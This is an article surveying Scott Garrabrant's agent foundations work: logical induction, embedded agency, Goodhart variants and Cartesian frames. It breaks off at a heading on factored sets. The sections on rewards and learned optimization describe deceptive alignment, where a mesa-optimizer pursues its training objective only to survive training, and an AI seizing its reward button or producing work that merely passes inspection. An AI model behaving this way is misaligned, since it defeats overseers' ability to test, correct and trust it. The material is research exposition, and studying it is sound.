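# Scott Garrabrant's agent foundations research: logical induction, embedded agency and factored sets

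## Logical uncertainty and logical induction, 2015 to 2017

Scott Garrabrant is a mathematician who works in agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical definitions of agency, reasoning and goals in the hope of making advanced AI understandable and safe. He earned a doctorate in combinatorics at the University of California, Los Angeles, and then joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where he stayed until its agent foundations team left in June 2024. People in the field mostly prove theorems about idealized reasoners and seldom train or test AI systems. They object that the standard theory of rational agents assumes a reasoner that has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it acts on. Garrabrant's first major result, logical induction, concerns the assumption of unlimited computing power.

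In the standard theory, an agent maximizes expected utility. For each action, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results, then picks the action with the highest total. One classical defence of this rule, and of the laws of probability behind it, uses the Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a woman will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20, pays out $1 whatever the weather, and keeps 20 cents. No Dutch book can be made against someone whose prices obey the laws of probability.

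Those laws do not allow uncertainty about arithmetic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi. Suppose the digit is a 7, and let φ be the sentence that says so. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, because in logic anything implies a true statement. If A implies B, the laws of probability require that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), so a reasoner who obeys them must be at least as sure of φ as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never computed the digit. Avoiding Dutch books also requires logical omniscience, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that she does not can take money from her for certain, as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990.

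Researchers call her predicament logical uncertainty. A person is logically uncertain about a fact when it follows from what they already know but they have not had time to compute or prove it. Uncertainty about an unseen coin toss is different, because no amount of thinking will remove it.

Garrabrant and various co-authors made three partial attempts at the problem in 2015 and 2016. The Benford test is to predict the leading digit of a power of 3 too large to compute. A good reasoner should give the digit 1 a probability of about 30%, the frequency that Benford's law predicts. Their algorithm passed, but it did not guarantee that the probabilities of related sentences would be consistent. Inductive coherence provided such a guarantee, but did not address sentences that look random. Under it, if exactly one of three sentences must be true, their probabilities should approach a sum of 1 before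 anyone knows which it is. A paper on online learning with unbounded delays dealt with forecasts whose answers may arrive arbitrarily late. It scored forecasters on sparse, well-separated predictions and did not cover logical relations between sentences.

### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant wrote with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, derives all of these properties from a single condition on betting.

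Time runs in days. A deductive process slowly produces theorems, and Dₙ is the finite set of sentences it has proved by day n, so D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. The usual example starts from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and takes Dₙ to be every sentence with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and must buy and sell shares at these prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents for a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, expresses a probability of 75%.

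The traders are betting strategies. On day n, a trader issues a list of orders, such as "buy three shares of φ, sell two of ψ", which it must compute in time polynomial in n. The size of each order can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can cause only a tiny change in an order.

The continuity rule is needed because sentences can refer to their own prices. For example, a sentence χ might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader should then buy χ below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, when it is false. A trader who could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the reasoner no safe price to post. If the trader's orders vary continuously with the price, there is some price in between at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

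What remains is to say when a trader has beaten the market. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader who buys one share a day eventually earns 50 cents on every purchase, and never has more than a fixed sum at risk before the proof appears. That is exploitation. The general definition has to cover bets that never pay out in cash. Suppose that arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but can settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5 on a portfolio worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility. So the definition values holdings across possible worlds. A world here is any assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not", and PC(Dₙ) is the set of worlds in which everything proved by day n is true. Write W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the value in world W of everything that the trader holds after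 n days, cash and debts included. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W in PC(Dₙ) }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not.

A computable sequence of prices P satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor over the deductive process D, if no trader computable in polynomial time exploits P relative to D. This is weaker than the old ban on Dutch books because it requires protection only against bookmakers of limited computing power and allows any finite loss. The choice of polynomial time is partly for convenience. A narrower class of traders would give a faster but less capable inductor.

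### Why the price of a digit approaches 10%

Suppose the reasoner sees a new sentence of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" each day and prices it at 50 cents. A trader that sells one share of each sentence receives 50 cents a day and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains 40 cents a day on average.

As it stands, this trader does not exploit the market. If proofs arrive more and more slowly, unsettled bets pile up. After a thousand of them, there is still a world, consistent with everything proved so far, in which all thousand digits are 7s and the trader has lost $500. This worst-case loss grows with the number of unsettled bets, so the set of possible values has no lower bound. The trader can fix this by selling one share, waiting until the deductive process has settled that digit, and only then selling another. Its unsettled risk then never exceeds 50 cents, and its settled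 winnings grow by about 40 cents a bet, so its total is bounded below but not above. With this change the trader does exploit the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep its price at 50 cents.

The argument works at any price other than 10 cents. A trader that sells whenever the price is above 11 cents, tapering its orders smoothly to satisfy the continuity rule, gains at least a cent per bet on average. If the price exceeded 11 cents by a fixed margin infinitely often, the trader could make infinitely many such bets. A trader that buys below 9 cents profits in the same way, and both thresholds can be set as close to 10 cents as one likes. So the price of the nth sentence on day n must tend to 10 cents. Once the digit becomes known, the price of that sentence goes to $0 or $1.

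The example needs digits that are harder to compute than the nth digit of pi. A program can find the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader could compute it by day n, and the prices would have to track the actual digits. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. This position is easy to write down, but it grows so fast with n that computing the digit is infeasible. They also assume that these digits look random to the traders, meaning that no trader can pick out a subsequence in which 7s appear more or less often than one time in ten.

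### How to construct the prices

The central theorem is that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor, whose prices satisfy the criterion. The proof builds one in three steps.

The simplest case is a single trader, which trades in finitely many sentences on any given day. A rule can raise the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lower the price of each one it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. The rule is continuous because the trader's orders are, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, for every sentence, the trader either places no order, buys at $1, or sells at $0, and none of these can make money in any world. A program cannot always find the fixed point exactly, but it can search through rational prices until it finds some at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars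 on day n, and so at most $1 over all days.

There are infinitely many traders, and some lose without limit, so if the construction simply added them together, the losses of the bad traders could cancel the winnings of the good ones. To prevent this, the construction makes a copy of each trader for every whole number b and shrinks that copy's orders whenever they might take its total losses past a budget of b dollars. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so at least one of its copies has a budget large enough that its orders are never shrunk.

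The last step merges all the copies into one trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These weights limit the combined losses of all the copies to $2. If any trader in the list exploited the market, its weighted profits would grow without bound, and since the other copies could lose at most $2, the merged trader's profits would too. But the reasoner sets each day's prices so that the merged trader never gains more than $1. So no trader in the list exploits the market.

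### What follows from the criterion

*Logical Induction* proves most of its results by showing that a defect in the prices would let some trader profit from it. If the price of a sentence swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high each time. So every price converges. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning they form a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of completing the axioms. Theorems get probability 1, refutable sentences get 0, and sentences the axioms neither prove nor refute get a probability strictly in between.

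Coherence in the limit is fairly easy to achieve, and Abram Demski had published a computable method for it in 2012. The stronger results are about timing. Suppose a program can quickly list a series of theorems whose proofs grow arbitrarily long. The price of the nth theorem on day n then tends to $1, long before the deductive process reaches its proof. Now suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The reasoner eventually prices "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day n, and the prices of the three separate outcomes sum to about $1 even while each remains in doubt.

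Calibration means that about 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents turn out to be true, but this holds only if the frequency of truth converges. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an example where it doesn't. They list sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit of pi decides the truth of every sentence in a block. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but a reasoner who sets that price will look badly wrong for very long stretches. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the reasoner's record returns to balance again and again. The average error does go to zero if the reasoner learns how its earlier predictions turned out before it makes the next one.

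The market also prices sentences about its own prices. When φ trades between 40 and 60 cents, the sentence "φ is trading between 40 and 60 cents today" eventually trades near $1, except when φ's price is very close to 40 or 60 cents. The price of paradoxical sentences like χ tends to 50 cents, where no trader has anything to gain. A logical inductor also has a form of self-trust. Roughly, conditional on tomorrow's price of a sentence being above 70 cents, today's probability for the sentence is at least about 70%. Proof-based systems cannot have this in a strong form, because Gödel's theorems prevent a consistent theory of arithmetic from proving its own consistency. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic has a weaker form of confidence in consistency. For any computable function f, however fast-growing, by day n it gives a probability near 1 to the claim that no contradiction has a proof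 shorter than f(n), but its limiting probability that arithmetic is consistent stays below 1.

### The limits, and a theorem from 2026

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers, and ten more followed. The best evidence that resistance to bookmakers is a natural condition is that so many other properties follow from it. "Logical Induction" leaves two of the other five unresolved. It rules out another, because no computable method of this kind can also become certain of every general law after seeing all its instances.

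The algorithm fails the remaining two, which are practical. It does not run efficiently, and it cannot "think about what to think about", meaning direct its effort to the questions that matter for a decision. The paper calls the whole account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Later attempts to derive a decision theory from it also ran into problems.

The guarantees hold only asymptotically, with poor bounds on how long convergence takes. One theorem in the paper shows that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is set to zero, and the same is true for any finite number of days. The criterion by itself therefore places no constraint on what a reasoner believes today, or in the next million years, and a sensible probability for a particular conjecture has to come from the particular algorithm. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical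 Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter statement of the theory, adds that the way the algorithm updates its probabilities "is not very transparent".

A more recent result shows why some such compromise is unavoidable. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable function can both give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and give the disjunction of any two sentences that Peano arithmetic proves incompatible the sum of their probabilities. If such a function were computable, a program could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each sentence or its negation so that everything accepted so far kept a positive probability. This would produce a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic that a program can list, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem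 rules out. Their result also excludes functions that a program can only approximate steadily from below or from above.

This result is consistent with the existence of computable logical inductors. Mercier and colleagues do not discuss logical induction, so this is an inference from the two sets of definitions. A logical inductor's prices on any one day are computable, but they do not respect all provable relations. In the 2016 construction, only finitely many sentences have a nonzero price on any day, so almost all theorems have a price of zero. The limiting prices do respect all provable relations, so by the new theorem they cannot be computable. They are computable only in the limit, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations but can never determine how close it has come. Mercier and colleagues prove that functions of this kind exist, and find them "wholly unsatisfying"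 for that reason.

Their objection applies fully to the limiting prices and partly to the daily prices, which also become well behaved only after an unknown delay. But the results on timing concern prices that a program computes on day n, and computability in the limit alone does not guarantee such results. Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that knows some logic and learns the rest. A logical inductor is a candidate, if one accepts a different function every day.

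### Uses and departures, 2024 to 2026

Some later researchers want a different kind of reasoning. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) imagine an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess based on those arguments. The arguments are written in a formal language but need not be proofs. Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no information, the estimate for each digit should be 4.5, for a total of 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 moves the total to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty digits bring it to the true value, 78.

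They explicitly contrast this with logical induction. A logical inductor reasons inductively, giving more weight to methods that have predicted well so far, whatever the reason for their success, whereas a heuristic estimator is meant to reason deductively from the arguments it is given. The difference matters for their intended application, explaining the behaviour of neural networks. The two approaches still share an ideal. A heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, so its estimate of its later, better-informed estimate should equal its present one, much as in the self-trust theorem. In 2024, heuristic estimation lacked an existence proof. Christiano and colleagues tried to replace the ideal with a measurable standard of accuracy over a range of problems, found in one test case that even a simple accurate estimator was computationally intractable, and concluded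 that this approach was unlikely to work.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves similar guarantees without a market. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by mixing all the hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with more weight on the simpler ones. The mixture belongs to the same class, but its forecasts for the next bit are in general computable only in the limit. A reflective oracle fixes this. It answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, and it answers at random when a definite answer would produce a paradox, which plays roughly the same role as continuity in Garrabrant's market. Kusum proves that her predictor's weighted average error goes to zero on every sequence where the weights add up to infinity, while the corresponding theorem for logical inductors guarantees convergence only under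 a condition on feedback. This comparison slightly overstates the oracle's advantage, because in her setting each outcome is visible before the next prediction, so slow settlement is never a problem, and because the predictor needs an oracle that no ordinary program can provide.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, applies the logical induction criterion unchanged to programs that can read each other's source code before playing a game. One known strategy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Two copies of it cooperate, but the method is all or nothing, and an agent facing an unfamiliar program may have to act before it finds a proof. Levine proposes that the agent use the probability a logical inductor assigns to "the opponent cooperates" as a graded forecast, revised as proofs come in. The agent must still decide how to act on that forecast, knowing that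 the opponent may be reading its code and forecasting its choice.

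## Embedded agency, Goodhart's law and learned optimization, 2017 to 2019

A logical inductor works with limited computing power, but it only sets prices and does not act. Garrabrant's next project, with his MIRI colleague Abram Demski, was about agents that are part of the world they act on. They presented it in 2018 as a series of illustrated posts, and then as a paper, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). The paper uses two characters to survey open problems informally.

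Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is a robot who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can rebuild herself, and her parts can work against her. Only one of her possible actions will ever happen, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare that action with the others.

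The best theory of agents like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, so AIXI cannot be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant want an equally clear theory of embedded agents like Emmy. They divide the obstacles into four problems: how such an agent makes decisions, how it models a world bigger than itself, how it passes its goals to a more capable successor, and how it keeps its own parts working toward those goals.

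### Why an agent might take the $5

Suppose an agent that cares only about money must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and the rules of its world. Let A be the value of the bill it takes and U the money it ends up with. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

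If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though this procedure looks safe. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which holds that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". Suppose P is provable. The agent then finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

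Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. An agent that acts on the shortest relevant proof does take the $10 here, but in an equivalent world whose workings are harder to trace, the shortest proof may be spurious. Adding a little uncertainty does not reliably help. An agent might always turn left because it believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case other things would go wrong too. That belief may be accurate, but it is useless for deciding which way to turn.

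Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, gave the same choice to an agent that relies on a logical inductor. Each day, the agent compares the inductor's expected payoffs for taking the $5 and for taking the $10. Garrabrant constructed an inductor in which a single trader starts with most of the wealth and bets that taking the $5 yields its true payoff and that taking the $10 yields nothing. The bets are conditional, so a bet about the $10 is void unless the agent takes the $10. The trader's bets keep the estimate for the $10 low, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 is then correct and its bet about the $10 is void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The logical induction criterion allows this because a bet against the low estimate for the $10 would also be void, so a trader who made it would gain nothing.

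Sam Eisenstat pointed out in reply that some logical inductors solve this version. These inductors respect propositional logic and give probability 1 to everything already proved, and here the agent can prove what each bill yields. The difficulty remains when an agent has to learn the results of its actions from experience.

One remedy is to force the agent to explore. Whenever the inductor's probability that the agent will take a given bill falls below a small number ε, the agent takes that bill. It then learns what the $10 yields, and in the long run takes the $5 at most a fraction ε of the time. But it will also try disastrous actions at about that rate, and exploring can lead it to the worse choice. Garrabrant shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about agents whose choices others can predict. Leaving out a scaling factor, the payoff is now the value of the bill taken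 plus 100p, where p is the inductor's probability that the agent will take the $5. An agent that reliably takes the $5 gets about 105, and one that reliably takes the $10 gets about 10. But the inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so p is the same whichever bill the agent tries. The $10 therefore pays 5 more on every trial, and the agent learns to take it.

A later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, defends using conditional expectations for "what if" estimates, arguing that a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose estimates differ from them. It also concedes that agents that use conditional expectations still do "silly things" in a related puzzle called Troll Bridge. The right answer is obvious to an onlooker, but whoever writes the puzzle has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. Garrabrant later studied this division with Cartesian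 frames and factored sets.

### Keeping a secret you do not have

Other agents' predictions also affect what an agent should do with information. In Garrabrant's *Counterfactual Mugging Poker Game* (2018), Alice receives a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if it is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High, so he does best by stating his honest belief. They play only once, and Bob reasons well about how Alice thinks. Alice's card is Low.

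If Alice shows a Low card, Bob gives a probability of 0 that it is High, and she loses nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is High. She would then lose $1 with a High card, so her expected loss before the deal is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says ½ and she loses 25 cents either way. Before the deal, Alice would therefore want to commit to hiding the card. Once she sees that it is Low, keeping that commitment costs her 25 cents, and she would have benefited from it only if the card had been High.

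An updateless agent pays the 25 cents. It chooses the policy that looks best before any observation and keeps to it afterwards, as Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The strongest argument for updatelessness is stability. Before the deal, an agent that would show a Low card would want, by its own decision rule, to rewrite itself into one that wouldn't.

The rule requires the earlier self to foresee everything it might learn. With two possible actions and ten yes-or-no observations, there are 1,024 situations and 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, and an agent that is still learning mathematics cannot list the situations. A logical inductor also has no fixed set of initial beliefs to go back to. Garrabrant therefore treats updatelessness about logical facts as a problem of delegation, in which an earlier self must hand control to a later self that knows more mathematics and that the earlier self does not understand.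 Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) suggests that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they would keep acting on bad initial beliefs and coordinate poorly with each other.

### A model smaller than the world

In the standard Bayesian account of learning, a reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts weight toward those that predict best. Most guarantees for this method assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. Emmy cannot count on that, because an exact model of her world would include an exact model of herself, which would take up all the room in her head.

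If the true hypothesis is not on a Bayesian's list, she still predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis that is, but her beliefs may never settle. Suppose she is sure that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, but the coin is fair. Chance runs of heads and tails will take her close to certainty in one hypothesis and then in the other, forever. The difficulty is worse when the world responds to the model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be accurate.

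In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), including Hutter, address this problem with a version of AIXI. Their agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe with the agent inside. They use reflective oracles, the same idealized device as in Kusum's predictor, to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. They prove that such agents can predict each other consistently, without an endless regress of "I think that you think".

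Their agents also treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under classical game theory, two identical programs should defect. One of these agents expects its copy to make the same choice, so it has a reason to cooperate. Their work is the most developed mathematical treatment of embeddedness to date, but it leaves out limits on computing power.

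### Handing over a goal

An agent may build a successor more capable than itself, or become one by learning. It then has to trust the successor without being able to predict its every action. Löb's theorem is a problem here too, because an agent whose trust in its successor rests on trust in its own proofs ends up inconsistent. An agent that trusts its successor without a reason may put off a task forever, always confident that its future self will do it.

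The agent also has to tell its successor what to aim for, and it can usually specify only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it for control. In December 2017 Garrabrant proposed that at least four mechanisms can cause this, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave simple models of each.

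Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy is inexact. Suppose a candidate's score is her true value plus random noise, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. If she scores 4, her expected value is 2, because value and noise contribute equally on average. An employer should still hire the top scorer, but should expect her value to be lower than her score.

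In extremal Goodhart, strong selection leads to cases where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart comes from raising the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a teacher raises her students' grades by changing them, which does not help the students learn. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

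The mechanisms call for different remedies. Correcting the estimate for noise can address regressional Goodhart, if we know how the noise behaves. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer to address extremal Goodhart. It picks at random from the best few percent of a set of actions that people already trust. If the proxy overrates trusted actions by 0.01 on average, it overrates the choice of a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% by at most 1 on average. But somebody has to supply the trusted set, and a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that also quantilize. Demski and Garrabrant warn that adversarial Goodhart tends to appear last, when optimization is strongest, so a system may pass every earlier test. The classification rests on toy models and examples, and Manheim and Garrabrant do not measure how often each mechanism occurs.

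Rewards raise a similar problem. If programmers press a button when an AI does well, a capable enough AI will try to seize the button. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent instead use its current estimate of the goal to judge the predicted results of each plan. A plan to tamper with the goal then scores badly, because the agent judges it by the original goal. This removes the incentive to seize the button, but the agent still has to learn what people want, and it might drug them into wanting something easier to provide.

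### Optimizers inside optimizers

An agent can also face adversaries among its own parts. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues developed this idea for neural networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it was one.

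Training a neural network is also a search. The training algorithm, called the base optimizer, adjusts the network's parameters to improve its score on a base objective chosen by the programmers. If the task rewards planning, training may produce a network that does its own searching, called a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" compares this to evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive fitness and produced humans, who plan ahead and sometimes decide not to have children.

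Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores, so training cannot favour one over the other. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that learned to reach something red will skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. They call matching the network's objective to the base objective "inner alignment", and matching the base objective to what the programmers intend "outer alignment".

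They were most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer understands the base objective but pursues it only to survive training and serve its own ends. It might stop once training was over. This is adversarial Goodhart, with the adversary inside the system. Demski and Garrabrant use a simple model to show why testing may not catch it. In the model, a safe program prints only 1s, and an unsafe one prints 1s for a while and then a 0. To be certain that a random program of a given length is safe, an observer would have to watch it for a time that grows with the program's length faster than any computable function. This is a worst case, and it assumes that nobody can examine the code, so it supports learning to read trained networks as much as it supports formal theory.

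The 2019 paper established a vocabulary for discussing mesa-optimizers and the possibility that they could arise. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that the conditions that produce them were "very poorly understood", and that their comparison with evolution would not hold up under close scrutiny. They also assumed that a system which searches will have coherent objectives. When Hubinger posted the work online under his username, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* (evhub, 2019), he credited the first four authors, including himself, with equal contributions, which suggests that Garrabrant, the fifth author, contributed less.

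### Is formal work the right response?

Garrabrant made his own case for formal work in two 2018 posts. In "Robustness to Scale" he proposed three tests for a safety plan: it should still work, or fail harmlessly, if the system becomes more capable, if it becomes less capable, or if one part becomes more capable than the others. A plan that is safe only if the AI learns human values exactly fails the second test. In "Optimization Amplifies" he argued that strong optimization magnifies slight differences between the stated goal and the intended one. An argument that holds in nearly every case therefore gives little protection, because the optimizer may seek out the exceptions. In "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019), he and Ramana Kumar argued for research on AI that works without detailed models of people. One reason they gave was that an AI that knows what its inspectors like can produce work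 that passes inspection without being safe.

By 2017 Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, one of MIRI's funders. That year he explained why he doubted MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" research. He agreed that theories like AIXI were unsatisfying and that design mistakes in an advanced AI could be catastrophic. But he knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix or design one. Few AI researchers outside MIRI supported the work, and he thought training AI to reason as humans do was more promising. He put the chance that MIRI's research would be very helpful at about 10%, or 20% if researchers did little other alignment work.

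Demski and Garrabrant reply that the aim is to remove confusion. They worry that developers will build powerful systems while relying on concepts of agency that fail once the agent is part of the world. They do not expect a future AI to fail because it is "bad at counterfactuals", or anyone to write one in formal logic. They compare their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call this the "deconfusion" case and distinguish it from more ambitious cases, such as that the research could produce a theory precise enough to build an agent from scratch. Supporters have not always made this distinction. In 2020, Demski wrote that he expected people to be able to build agents "from the ground up" at some point.

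The reply answers the objection that nobody will build an AI from these formalisms, but it is less effective against Dewey's other doubts. He had already considered the comparison with basic science, and thought that if the work were good basic science, more outside researchers would have recognized it. He allowed that MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual writing style might explain some of their indifference, but conversations with technical advisers persuaded him that these factors did not explain most of it.

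## Cartesian frames and factored sets, 2020 to 2025

Whoever writes a decision problem chooses where the agent ends and which variables describe the problem. For an embedded agent, neither choice is obvious. The same worker can be an agent, part of a company, or part of a colleague's environment. After "Embedded Agency", Garrabrant looked for a way to describe agents, choices and time without fixing the agent's boundary or the variables in advance. He proposed Cartesian frames in 2020 and finite factored sets in 2021.

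### What an agent can control and observe

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that maps each pair of options, a in A and e in E, to the resulting world a · e. A small frame is easiest to read as a matrix, with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's. It is called "Cartesian" because it separates the agent from the environment, and a "frame" because other frames can divide the same worlds differently. The agent might be a football team in one frame and a single player in another, with her teammates as part of the environment.

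Garrabrant's slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020) give the example of an agent who learns the weather before deciding whether to take an umbrella.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

A fact about the world, such as "she has an umbrella", corresponds to the set S of worlds in which it is true. The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S, and prevent S if some row lies entirely outside it. She controls S if she can do both. In this frame she controls whether she has an umbrella, because she can choose always or never to carry one, and she also controls whether her umbrella matches the weather. She does not control whether it rains, because every row contains one rainy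 world and one sunny one.

An agent can observe S if her choices can depend on S in every possible way. This means that for any two rows a and b, some row gives the same world as a whenever the outcome is in S, and the same world as b whenever it is not. Here she can observe rain. For instance, "carry only in rain" gives the same world as "always carry" when it rains and the same world as "never carry" when it is sunny. If the matrix had only its top two rows, no row would do this, and the frame would describe someone who chooses without knowing the weather.

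An agent cannot both control and observe the same fact. Suppose she could do both for S. Since she controls S, some row a lies inside S and some row b lies outside it. Since she observes S, some row must copy b when its outcome is in S and copy a when it is not. But if that row's outcome is in S, it equals b's outcome, which is outside S, and if it is outside S, it equals a's outcome, which is inside. Both cases are contradictory, so no such row exists. In the umbrella example, the row would be the option of carrying an umbrella if and only if she is not carrying one.

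These definitions have some odd consequences. An agent with only one option can observe everything, because she trivially follows every conditional policy, while an agent who can pick any world outright can observe nothing. Garrabrant accepts this in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, his first post on the subject, because an observation here is only something the agent can condition her choices on. Adding a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born puts the meteor world in every row, so she no longer controls anything, not even whether she has an umbrella. Garrabrant's "assume" operation deletes the meteor column and restores her control.

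Frames can also describe agents inside other agents. An additive subagent has the same columns but fewer rows, like someone who has committed to never carrying an umbrella. A multiplicative subagent is like one member of a team, with her teammates' choices moved into the columns. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) prove in *Cartesian Frames*, a paper for philosophers, that any subagent can be reached in two steps. The larger agent first commits to using only some of its options, then splits into team members.

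The same paper shows how to change the level of description. Suppose someone may ask for chocolate, and otherwise gets whichever fruit is available, an apple or an orange. If the worlds record which snack she gets, the environment has four distinct options, because either fruit may be available with or without chocolate. If the worlds record only how much she enjoys the snack, and she likes both fruits equally, options that differ only in the fruit become identical, leaving two.

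A frame has no built-in notion of time, so Garrabrant represented the passing of time by moving an agent's past choices into the environment. For example, once a chess player has made her first move, that move is part of the environment in the frame for the rest of her game. She no longer controls it, but she can now observe her opponent's reply. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant judged that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture time and proposed a different structure.

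### Factored sets

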